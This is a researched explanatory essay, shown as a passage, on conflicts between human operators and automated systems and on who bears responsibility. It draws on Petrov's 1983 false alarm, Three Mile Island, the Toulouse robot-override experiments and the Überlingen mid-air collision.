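# Conflicts between human and automated decisions, and who is responsible for the outcome

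## Human responsibility, machine autonomy and the ways they conflict

In many systems, a person and a machine can both determine what happens next. A pilot shares control of an aircraft with a flight computer, and a driver shares the steering with a lane-keeping system. The person and the machine usually agree, but when they do not, one decision has to prevail, and if harm follows, somebody has to answer for it. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have long asked whose decision should take effect. Philosophers and lawyers have asked who is responsible for the result. The answers to these questions increasingly differ as machines make more of the decisions, because a human is still held responsible under law and custom.

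Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre of Oko, a satellite system that watched for American missile launches. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Weggemans (2025) recounts what followed in *Computer says no*, a thesis on why people obey digital systems. Oko reported one missile, then four more, and displayed the words "HIGH RELIABILITY". If the missiles were real, they would land within twenty minutes. Protocol required Petrov to report the attack to his superiors, and a retaliatory strike would probably have followed. Instead, he told them that the system had malfunctioned. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he did so because five missiles seemed an odd way to start a nuclear war, he did not entirely trust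 the newly installed system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later admitted that it had been a fifty-fifty guess. The satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds over North Dakota for a launch.

On 28 March 1979, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode an automatic safety system that was working correctly. At four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but the valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out through it. About two minutes later, two emergency pumps started automatically and sent some 1,000 gallons a minute into the cooling system. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. Their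 training had taught them never to let the system fill up completely. Within a few minutes one of them, Edward Frederick, switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Steam soon formed in the reactor and pushed more water into the pressurizer, which seemed to confirm the operators' mistaken conclusion. The valve stayed open for two hours and twenty-two minutes, and as much as two thirds of the core may have been uncovered. Investigators concluded that if the crew had left the pumps running, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience.

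In both cases a human made the final decision. A rule that people may always overrule the machine had a good result in the Soviet bunker and a bad one in Pennsylvania.

### Automation, autonomy and authority

A missile-warning centre and a reactor control room are both socio-technical systems, in which people, machines, procedures and organisations together carry out a task. The Soviet warning system consisted of the satellites and their software, Petrov, the protocol he broke and the superiors who accepted his word. Any of these could have changed the outcome.

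The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines automation broadly, as a device independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. Engineers often define it more narrowly, as carrying out steps that designers fixed in advance, whereas an autonomous system assesses the situation and chooses among actions itself. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, illustrate the distinction by comparing a washing machine with a scouting mission. By their test, a cruise missile is automatic because people make all its choices before launch. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island were also automatic, since they started because the pressure had dropped. Autonomy in this sense has nothing to do with free will. It is also relative, since a robot may be autonomous from its operator for one goal,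 such as avoiding obstacles, and depend on the operator for everything else.

Authority is used here in its engineering sense, the power to control something against the wishes of another agent. Tessier and Dehais tie it to a particular resource, such as a rudder or a pump, and rank its strength in steps, which matter for their robot experiment. An authority conflict arises when the human and the machine pursue incompatible actions on something both can control. In an override, one of them replaces the other's decision with its own. Frederick's hand on the pump controls was a clear override. Petrov's case differs a little because Oko could not launch anything. The conflict was over what was true, and his report replaced the computer's verdict. A machine with no power to act can still determine the outcome if people defer to it, which is why Weggemans uses "authority" to mean people's willingness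 to accept a digital system's output.

### What it takes to be responsible

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about machines. Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, and an object can have it without being blamed. Frederick was causally responsible for the reduced flow of water, and the relief valve for the leak. Role responsibility is the duty to see to something. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, was in charge of both reactors on the site whether or not he touched a switch that morning. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Legal responsibility is liability in law, and a company can owe compensation for a harm even if none of its staff deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that these meanings overlap and that philosophers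 still dispute where moral responsibility begins.

Under the principle of human responsibility, a human, never the machine, must answer for what a system does. A pump, for example, cannot explain its actions or pay damages. Some philosophers have asked whether only humans can bear moral responsibility, but the principle remains the working assumption in most fields where people and machines share decisions.

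Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He may not have one if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he ignored a sign above the button or threw away the instructions the gym gave him when it hired him.

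Three Mile Island shows how hard it is to judge whether ignorance is culpable when people rely on instruments to know what is happening. A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the relief valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. So far they resemble John with his light switch. But the recorded temperature of the pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The crew discounted this because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and the pipe usually ran hot. The investigators put much of the blame on training that had not prepared the crew for such an accident. The plant's owner and the reactor's manufacturer had provided that training, so some of the responsibility belongs to people who were not in the control room.

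More autonomy in the machine weakens both conditions. The operator has less control, because they contribute less to the outcome and often have less time to step in. The remaining human contributions are spread across designers, testers, managers and regulators, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia's standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and slow investigation of earlier incidents all played a part. Leveson and Turner, the engineers who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

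Automation also limits what users know. They see only a fraction of what a computer does and seldom understand the models that produce the figures they see. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had no bearing on patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she didn't notice when the machine was about to deliver an overdose.

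A person who supervises an autonomous system often has the same role responsibility as the person who once did the work by hand, but has less influence over the work and sees less of it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this creates a "responsibility gap", and the anthropologist M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who takes the blame anyway. Neither outcome is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contributing to an accident along with many others does not excuse people, since many of them could have acted differently. Having many contributors does make it harder to identify the person who should answer for the accident and make amends.

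### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In 2012 engineers working on HAVEit, a European Union project on highly automated cars and trucks, proposed that designers should match four things: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability means having the skill and resources, including time, to act. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do. Control is the influence the actor actually has on events. Responsibility is both a duty that designers, employers or lawmakers assign beforehand and a judgement that others make afterwards. Under their rule, nobody should have more responsibility than their authority covers, or more authority than their ability covers, and whoever exercised more control should bear more of the responsibility. Where the machine exercised control, the responsibility falls to the people behind it, such as its developers.

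Suppose that a railway puts an employee in charge of a driverless train and holds that employee responsible for every collision. If the employee has a screen but no brake, they have responsibility without authority. If the railway then installs an emergency brake, but the train's computer gives only half a second's warning before it fails, the employee has authority without ability, since nobody can read the warning and reach the brake in that time. Earlier warnings or a smaller share of the blame would bring the employee's responsibility back in line with their ability, but the employee cannot make either change. Designers and managers distribute responsibility, authority and ability before the train runs, and investigators and courts revisit that distribution after a crash.

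A person's belief about who is in control can also differ from what the machine has registered. If the driver of an automated car believes that the car is steering, while the software registers the driver as steering, nobody steers and the car may crash. If both act as though they were in control, their steering inputs conflict. The HAVEit engineers considered this conflict the lesser problem, because an explicit handover to the driver ends it.

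### What automation does to the person in reserve

Matching responsibility to ability is hard because automation changes the ability of the people who work with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of how this happens, focusing mainly on process plants. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. These are the hard parts of the job, and automating the easy parts makes them harder.

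Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. A veteran who has spent years monitoring automatic controls may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something is wrong and the process calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant also fades when it isn't used. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from a computer immediately has no time to do this.

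Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible, though it looks like the easy half of the job. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asked the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow those decisions in real time and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

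The crew at Three Mile Island faced a high water level together with low pressure, a combination they had never met in the plant or the simulator, and about a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the crew, said afterwards that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

Later experiments with pilots support Bainbridge more strongly on thinking skills than on manual flying. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reviews several of them. Casner and colleagues put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots had kept their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand, but they navigated worse without the flight management computer and were worse at recognising failures. An earlier study of 110 professional pilots by Young and colleagues found weaker manual flying among those who relied on automation, so the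 evidence on manual skill is divided. Attention also drifted in a study of eighteen pilots, where thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 21 per cent of those reported when everything went to plan and 7 per cent when it did not. The loss of diagnostic skill matters most for conflicts with a machine, because a person considering an override has to work out whether they or the machine is mistaken.

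Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge advised against building a plant if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

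Machines can make decisions with varying degrees of autonomy. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale that engineers still use. In the later wording that Gawron reproduces, the computer offers no help at level 1, acts only with the human's approval at level 5, gives the human a limited time to veto its action at level 6, and decides everything and ignores the human at level 10. The level 6 veto is useful only if the person can use it in time. Tessier and Dehais add that such scales are abstract and lack rules for moving between levels, which is often when human and machine conflict.

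### Who is right and whose decision prevails

The outcome of a conflict depends on who is right and whose decision takes effect, which gives four possibilities. Two of the examples below are real, from 1979 and 1983. The other two are hypothetical versions of the same events with the machine in charge.

| | The human's decision prevails | The machine's decision prevails |
|---|---|---|
| **The human is right** | The human stops a machine error: Petrov reports a malfunction. | A machine error takes effect: Oko's alarm launches a counterstrike by itself. |
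| **The machine is right** | A human error takes effect: the Three Mile Island crew cuts back the emergency cooling. | The machine stops a human error: the pumps keep running because the crew cannot turn them down. |

In real events, human and machine may both be wrong, or the machine may be right in one respect and misleading in another. At Three Mile Island, for example, the pumps started correctly, but the panel light gave a false impression of the valve's position. Formal authority also does not always determine the outcome. A person who is entitled to overrule the computer may go along with it out of habit, so that the machine's decision prevails even though no one gave it that power.

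Designers must settle who has final authority years before a conflict occurs, but who was right usually becomes clear only afterwards. Petrov had to wait about twenty-three minutes to find out. Giving people the last word lets them correct the machine's mistakes, but also lets their own mistakes through. If the machine has the last word, its mistakes go through even when a person present might have prevented them. Tessier and Dehais describe the same trade-off in robots. A robot that alone controls its level of autonomy may react faster, but operators cannot take over when they believe it is behaving wrongly. When only the operator can change the level, the operator can anticipate trouble and step in, but may do so too slowly or in error. Designs that let both sides take the initiative seem better in principle, but in one such scheme Tessier and Dehais found no answer to who should have priority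 when operator and robot disagree.

One way to decide whether the human or the machine should have final authority is to compare expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is right when the two disagree, *H* the loss when a wrong human decision prevails, and *M* the loss when a wrong machine decision prevails. The average loss per disagreement is *p* × *H* if the human has final authority and (1 − *p*) × *M* if the machine does. If the machine is right in nine disagreements out of ten, human authority is still the better choice when a machine error causes more than nine times the loss of a human one. An accidental nuclear launch might well be that much worse than a missed attack, though a missed attack would be terrible too.

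The value of *p* must be estimated only from cases in which the human and the machine disagree. A warning system that is right 999 times in a thousand may still be wrong in most of the cases in which a competent officer objects to it. The value of *p* can also change. If operators lose their diagnostic skill in the way Bainbridge described, their objections become less reliable, and automation will have helped strengthen the case for machine authority.

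Even a perfect estimate would not account for responsibility. If the estimate shows that the machine is safer and the designer removes the override, fewer people may die, but the operator who must answer for the system can no longer stop it. The operator then fails to meet the control condition for blame in exactly the cases where the machine goes wrong. Keeping the operator responsible would be unfair by both the HAVEit engineers' standard and the philosophers'. Moving responsibility to the manufacturer would bring responsibility and control back together, provided that the law allows it and the manufacturer accepts it. Those who want people to make the final decision, most insistently in the debate on weapons, ask for "meaningful human control", which a button alone does not provide.

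In ordinary driving, only the driver of a HAVEit vehicle could change the level of automation, though the car could propose a change. The car could increase its own share of control if an emergency left the driver no time to react, or if the driver ignored repeated requests to take over. If the driver still did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop. The driver could take back control even during an emergency manoeuvre. The HAVEit engineers knew that this left authority with a person who, at that moment, lacked the ability to use it, but they accepted the mismatch because the rules of the time required that a driver could always override the car.

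## An experiment with a robot that turns back while its operator is working

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which neither the operator nor the robot had final authority, whereas the HAVEit engineers gave it to the car's driver. Thirteen defence staff at ISAE, a French aerospace institute in Toulouse, drove a ground robot by joystick from a closed room at the institute while the robot moved outdoors, out of their sight. All had operated robots before. Their screen showed a panoramic video from the robot's camera, a map, the current stage of the mission, the control mode, and the condition of the battery and sensors.

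The operator drove the robot in manual mode. In supervised mode it followed waypoints on its own, but the operator could take control by moving the joystick and kept it until they released the joystick. A mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area, scanned for a striped metal panel and then prompted the operator to take over. The operator had to compare the messages on the two sides of the panel ("OK" on the front, "KO" on the back), which were legible only from within 1.5 metres, so they had to steer carefully. While they were doing this, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot switched to supervised mode and set off for base by the shortest route.

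The battery icon on the screen turned orange, with the words "Low battery" below it. The new mode, "Supervised", flashed twice, and the mission stage changed to "Back to base". The participants had learned to recognise four possible faults and had dealt with each once in training, and the researchers had checked that they understood the procedures. For a low battery, the instruction was to let the robot return immediately.

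Nine of the thirteen kept steering. Whenever they released the stick the robot began to roll away, so they took hold of it again and drove back to the panel. They had fifty seconds to work out what was happening and never did. Afterwards all nine said that the robot had surprised them and that they had noticed neither the battery warning nor the other changes. The remaining four noticed the fault and let the robot go. An electrocardiogram and a head-mounted eye tracker recorded how the two groups differed during the conflict:

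| | Nine who kept steering | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Average number of screen areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| People who looked at the battery display | 0 | 4 |

Psychologists call the nine participants' behaviour perseveration, which means carrying on with an activity after the reason for it has gone. It often comes with attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one display or task for so long that they miss important information elsewhere. Tessier and Dehais cite a report by the French air accident investigators that attributes more than 40 per cent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to tunnelling. The participants may have persisted because people find a goal harder to drop the longer and harder they have worked for it,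 or because stress narrowed their attention. Dehais and colleagues think stress is the more likely explanation, because reading the panel was no more visually demanding after the battery event than before it.

The figures do not establish that the conflict narrowed anyone's attention. The nine participants' heart rates and time on the video had been rising before the battery event, and nobody performed the same task without a conflict for comparison. The four who let go had looked around the screen more from the start of the mission and had lower heart rates during the search. Narrowed attention may therefore have come first and caused the conflict, since an operator who had seen the warning would have had little reason to fight the robot. Tessier and Dehais allow for effects in both directions. In their account, an unexpected change of plan starts a conflict, which narrows the operator's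 attention, and the resulting poorer grasp of the situation prolongs the conflict.

The sample was also small. The researchers ran no statistical tests on the group of four and conceded that chance might explain part of the perseveration. They used only one conflict, because the other three faults could not create one between the robot and its operator. The participants were familiar with robots but had trained on this one for only about twenty minutes, so the result may not apply to professionals with months of practice.

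Some operators looked at the warning signs and still did not understand the situation. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010), an earlier account of the same scenario, lists fourteen participants, ten of whom persisted. Seven of those ten had looked at one or more of the three signs, and one had looked at the battery icon without understanding the situation. The four who understood had all looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign, and they took between 6 and 35 seconds to do so.

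Nobody had to answer for the outcome of the experiment, because the experimenter had staged the fault. If a real battery had died and the robot had been lost, the operator would have seemed to blame, because they knew the rule, had practised it and had three signs in front of them. But most of the other trained operators made the same mistake, which suggests that the display and the rule for sharing control were at least as much to blame.

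### Three strengths of authority

Tessier and Dehais define three increasing levels of authority that an agent can have over a resource, here the robot's steering. With access, an agent can use the resource but has to wait if the other agent already has it. With pre-emptability, it can take the resource from the other agent at any moment. With a control guarantee, once it has the resource, the other agent can't take it away. Authority always holds between two particular agents, so an operator may be able to pre-empt the robot but not a supervisor with an emergency switch.

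One agent's gain is the other's loss. If the operator receives a control guarantee, the robot loses pre-emptability by definition. The possible combinations lead to different results when both want to steer:

| Robot | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Whoever is steering continues, and the other waits. |
| Access | Pre-emptability | The operator can take over at any time and keep control. |
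| Pre-emptability | Access | The robot can take over at any time and keep control. |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take control from the other, and neither can keep it. |

Tessier and Dehais place the experiment in the bottom row. The robot took the steering from the operator at the battery event, the operator took it back with the joystick, and the robot resumed its journey when the operator let go. The rules allowed each move but did not set when the exchange should stop. It could end only if one side gave up its goal or something outside the rules intervened, such as a dead battery or the end of the experiment. The operator had a slight advantage, because after its first seizure the robot regained control only when the operator released the stick. An operator who held on could have kept the robot at the panel until the power ran out.

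Mercier and colleagues designed software to settle such conflicts. It represents a plan as a graph of dependencies. Reaching the base, for example, requires navigation, which requires steering and energy. A conflict arises when two users claim something they cannot share, or when something in use disappears, such as the battery's energy. The software first looks for a new plan that preserves both goals under the existing authority. If it finds none, it may change who has authority over what. It drops a goal only if that also fails. If an operator steers too close to an obstacle, for instance, the robot temporarily gains the right to take over the steering, called pre-emptability, and moves to a safe distance.

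### Who may change the allocation

Engineers call it adaptive autonomy when only the machine can change a robot's level of autonomy, adjustable autonomy when only the human can, and mixed initiative when both can.

The participants in Toulouse had a form of mixed initiative. With adaptive autonomy, the robot would have driven home whatever the operator did with the joystick. That is the right result if the battery is low, but not if the sensor is faulty. With adjustable autonomy, the robot would have displayed its warning and waited for the operator to hand over control. The nine participants who missed the warning would probably have carried on until the battery died.

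Mixed initiative has produced similar struggles when the human was right. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), twelve volunteers used a real robot to search offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. With the joystick alone, they took 366 seconds on average. When they could also switch the robot to autonomous driving, they took 328 seconds. When the software could switch modes too, they took 350 seconds, and the average number of switches rose from nine to fifteen. The 350-second average was not statistically distinguishable from either of the others.

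The software compared the robot's movement with an ideal route and took over when the gap grew large. Some operators drove closer to a sign to read the lettering. The software counted this as poor performance and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back to finish reading. Several participants called the software intrusive but also said some of its switches made sense.

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the software that also took account of the operator. It used a webcam to judge from the operator's head position whether they were attending to the screen, and estimated from the robot's path where they were trying to go. The robot took over if the operator looked away while driving, but did not intervene if they seemed to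 be exploring. Thirteen people tried the old and new versions in a simulated disaster site. With the new version, the average number of conflicts per run fell from 9.9 to 4.8, and collisions fell from 1.2 to 0.2. The operators were mostly novices and the robot was simulated, but the experimenters' and participants' counts of conflicts agreed closely.

These additions would probably not have helped in Toulouse. The nine participants were staring at the screen, so the software would have classed them as attentive from webcam images, and a rule that protects exploration would have left the robot beside the panel. Knowing what the operator wants helps the software yield when the operator has a good reason, but it does not help the software detect that the operator has missed something.

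*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a rule of this kind for software agents. Before they act, ask or return control, they should weigh the quality of a decision against delay and the effort of coordinating. It adds that agents with more autonomy should still respect the limits a user has chosen.

### Finding conflicts in advance and as they happen

Designers can look for some conflicts before anyone uses a system, for example with a Petri net. This is a diagram of "places", which represent states, and "transitions", which represent changes between them. Tokens mark the current states. A transition can fire only if every place that leads into it holds a token, and firing moves the tokens to the next places. A designer can use one token for the machine's state and another for the operator's knowledge of it. Both tokens move when the operator notices a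 change. If the operator misses it, only the machine's token moves, and any later transition that needs the two tokens in matching places can never fire. Such a "dead" transition is a sign of conflict. A computer can search for these transitions, while listing every possible mismatch between the machine and the operator's beliefs by hand would be close to impossible.

In *What the heck is it doing*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais apply the method to a July 2011 incident with a small helicopter drone belonging to the French aerospace laboratory Onera. The drone was flying towards its first waypoint when it began to rain. A safety pilot took manual control and, while trying to land, accidentally flew over that waypoint. The software recorded the first phase as complete and moved on to the second. The ground display did not update the crew's procedure, because it accepted such updates only under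 automatic flight. When the rain stopped, the safety pilot switched automatic flight back on and the drone headed for the second waypoint. The crew, who expected it to fly to the first, began to panic. In the Petri net, the crew's side was stuck in the first phase, because the event that would have moved it on had already happened and would not recur.

The analysis offers two remedies: require both agents to take part in the change, or tell the other agent about it. Telling a human is less certain to work, because a person may miss or misread the message.

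In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tested whether dead transitions predict trouble for people. They designed an autopilot, found three such transitions in its Petri net and exposed ten light-aircraft pilots to all three in a simulator. The pilots knew the purpose of the study and had practised each situation beforehand.

In one situation, air traffic control told the pilot to level off below another aircraft, but the autopilot climbed to avoid exceeding a speed limit. One pilot prevented the conflict by slowing down, and only one of the nine who met it kept a safe distance. In another, a brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot just before the aircraft reached its assigned altitude. All ten pilots noticed and seven corrected it in time. In the last, the autopilot levelled off when it should have descended. Eight of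 the nine pilots who met this conflict noticed it, but only one resolved it, and most thought the autopilot had broken down. The Petri net had identified all three places where people would struggle, but not how much they would struggle. The method may also miss some conflicts. The pilots always met the three in the same order, and their workload differed from one to the next.

The robot's return to base was harder to catch with a Petri net because the change appeared on the screen, so the model shows a conflict only if the designer assumes that the operator will overlook the signs. Tessier and Dehais therefore also tried to detect tunnelling directly. They combined heart rate with the time spent on the video, the number of screen areas viewed and the number of shifts between them, and converted the result into a green, yellow or red alert. In two cases, the alert turned red during manual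 steering. It stayed red for a participant who never understood the conflict, and returned to green about ten seconds after the conflict ended for one who did. In both cases the alert showed that the participant was absorbed in the task, but it could not predict who would miss the warning.

### Changing the display

Adding another alarm may not help people who are already ignoring alarms. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) instead briefly removed the video people were staring at. Of the 23 participants who took part in the robot scenario, twelve had the ordinary display. For the other eleven, the video vanished for one second when the battery event occurred, then an explanation of the robot's behaviour replaced it for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation laid over it for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

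Eight of the twelve participants with the ordinary display persisted. All eleven in the other group understood what had happened, and ten let the robot go home. Their heart rates averaged 1.6 beats per minute above rest during the conflict, compared with 11.5 in the ordinary group. They spent 60 per cent of the time looking at the video, compared with 91 per cent in the ordinary group. Nine of the eleven moved their eyes to another part of the screen during the one second that the video was blank.

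The one participant who kept steering did so deliberately, believing that enough power remained. Because of the display, this operator knew about the fault and disagreed with the decision to turn back rather than misunderstanding it. If the robot had been lost, this operator would have been much easier to hold responsible than someone who had never seen the warning. In an earlier flight-simulator study by members of the same team, two of thirteen pilots also continued to land after a similar intervention, although they knew the danger.

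The experiment does not show which part of the intervention worked, because the new display blanked the video, put an explanation in the centre of the screen and stopped the robot, and no group received the explanation alone. The researchers also triggered the display at the moment of the fault, so they did not test whether a computer could detect tunnelling and choose the right time. They advised designers to reserve the technique for serious hazards where ordinary alerts have failed, since hiding information even briefly can be dangerous.

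The Toulouse publications are probably not independent replications. The 2010, 2011 and 2012 papers report fourteen, twelve and thirteen people with the ordinary display, and in each paper four let the robot go. Most likely, the papers describe largely the same participants with different exclusions. The reported success of the new display also varies, from ten of twelve people to nine or ten of eleven. The later analysis left out one participant with faulty eye-tracking data. Another participant took 26 seconds to give up control, which some counts seem to treat as a success and others as a failure.

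No other laboratory seems to have repeated the experiment, though related work has continued. The review *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes a search-and-rescue system that estimated the operator's attention during the mission and adjusted the division of authority accordingly. Removing what a person is fixated on remains less well tested. *The Attention-Aware Pipeline* (2026), a study of displays that respond to the viewer's gaze, lists as an open question whether removing it reduces tunnelling in one person reading sheet music. It also predicts a difficulty for any system that removes things automatically, because changing the display changes where the person looks, and the system relies on the person's gaze to decide what to change next.

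## The Überlingen collision of 2002: a controller and a warning system give opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller ordered the crew of a Russian Tupolev airliner to descend while a computer on board instructed them to climb. The crew had sole control of their aircraft, unlike the operator in the Toulouse experiment, who competed with a robot for the steering. The crew descended, and 36 seconds after the computer's first instruction they collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, including 52 children.

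The computer was part of TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The Boeing carried the same equipment, and its crew followed their computer's instructions. A gap in aviation's rules was central to the collision. The rules did not settle whether a pilot should obey the controller or the computer when the two disagree.

### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers signals from the ground with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS also sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate where they are and how fast they are approaching. It needs no ground equipment, so it keeps working when a controller makes a mistake. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, describes the system in detail.

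TCAS bases its warnings on time rather than distance, because faster aircraft need to start avoiding each other when they are further apart. In its simplest form, the calculation divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing, which gives the time left until the closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when that time falls to about 48 seconds. The words "traffic, traffic" sound in the cockpit and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by and the other crew would not know what manoeuvre to expect.

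If the two aircraft are still on course to pass too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory at about 35 seconds. This is an instruction to climb or descend, never to turn. The two aircraft's computers coordinate by radio, so one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The designers assumed that each pilot would respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the aircraft do not separate as predicted, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet per minute or, in some circumstances, reverse the instructions.

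The system gave its warnings on time. The Tupolev and the Boeing were closing at about 0.2 nautical miles per second. They were 9.94 nautical miles apart at the traffic advisory, about 50 seconds before the collision, and 7.11 nautical miles apart at the resolution advisory, about 36 seconds before it.

TCAS could not operate the controls of either aircraft. It could transmit resolution advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated this function, so a controller learned of an advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio.

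### The last fifty seconds

Zurich's control centre was responsible for this part of German airspace, and Peter Nielsen was the only controller working. His colleague was resting, which the centre's managers had allowed on quiet nights for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that alerted controllers to aircraft on converging paths. The main telephone system was also out of service, and the backup did not work. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their radar two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. The rules did not let them give instructions to aircraft under another centre's control.

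Nielsen also had to guide a late arrival into Friedrichshafen airport. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, this meant moving back and forth between two radar screens about ten feet apart. He noticed the conflict only after TCAS had issued its traffic advisory.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory on both aircraft, which are flying at 36,000 feet. |
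| 21:34:49 | Nielsen starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:56 | As he finishes, the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain has switched off the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | Nielsen repeats his order to the Tupolev, and its crew acknowledge it. |
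| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing. |
| 21:35:13 | Nielsen tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is ahead on its right. It is ahead on its left. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but Nielsen is busy with the Friedrichshafen arrival. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev. The aircraft are 1.5 nautical miles apart and less than 100 feet apart in altitude. |
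| 21:35:32 | They collide at 34,890 feet. |

Unlike most of the Toulouse operators, the Tupolev's crew noticed the warning system. They had been discussing the Boeing's symbol on the TCAS display for more than a minute, and three seconds after the resolution advisory the copilot pointed out the "climb" instruction. The instructor in the right-hand seat answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot flying then pulled back on the control column for a few seconds. BFU investigators thought he was probably steadying the descent, though he may have been reacting to the advisory. Nielsen's second order interrupted the discussion, and the pilot pushed the nose down again.

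Several things made the crew more likely to follow the controller than the warning system. They already expected to have to manoeuvre when he gave his order, seven seconds before the advisory, and they had started to obey it by the time the advisory came. He then repeated the order urgently. He also gave the wrong position for the other aircraft, so the instructor looked for it on the wrong side. The crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but at night and without a visible horizon they could not judge its height. The navigator thought it would pass below them, which would have been a reason to climb.

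The investigators concluded that only the copilot, who had no official duties on the flight and was sitting behind the others, had understood the importance of the advisory. The instructor was the airline's chief pilot. It was unclear who was formally in command, because the airline's documents named the pilot on the left as commander, while the Russian aviation ministry's rules indicated that the instructor was. The investigators considered the instructor to be in command.

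The conflict was harder to resolve because the Tupolev's crew had less practice with TCAS than the Boeing's. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to resolution advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS and passed examinations on it, but their airline had no simulator with the system, and according to the airline none of them had faced an advisory in flight. Russia did not require TCAS in its airspace, and in the first half of 2002 the commander had made twelve flights in regions that did, and the instructor four.

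### Which combinations would have avoided the collision

Nielsen's order came too late to keep the aircraft the required minimum distance apart, but it could still have prevented a collision. He had told only the Tupolev to descend. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

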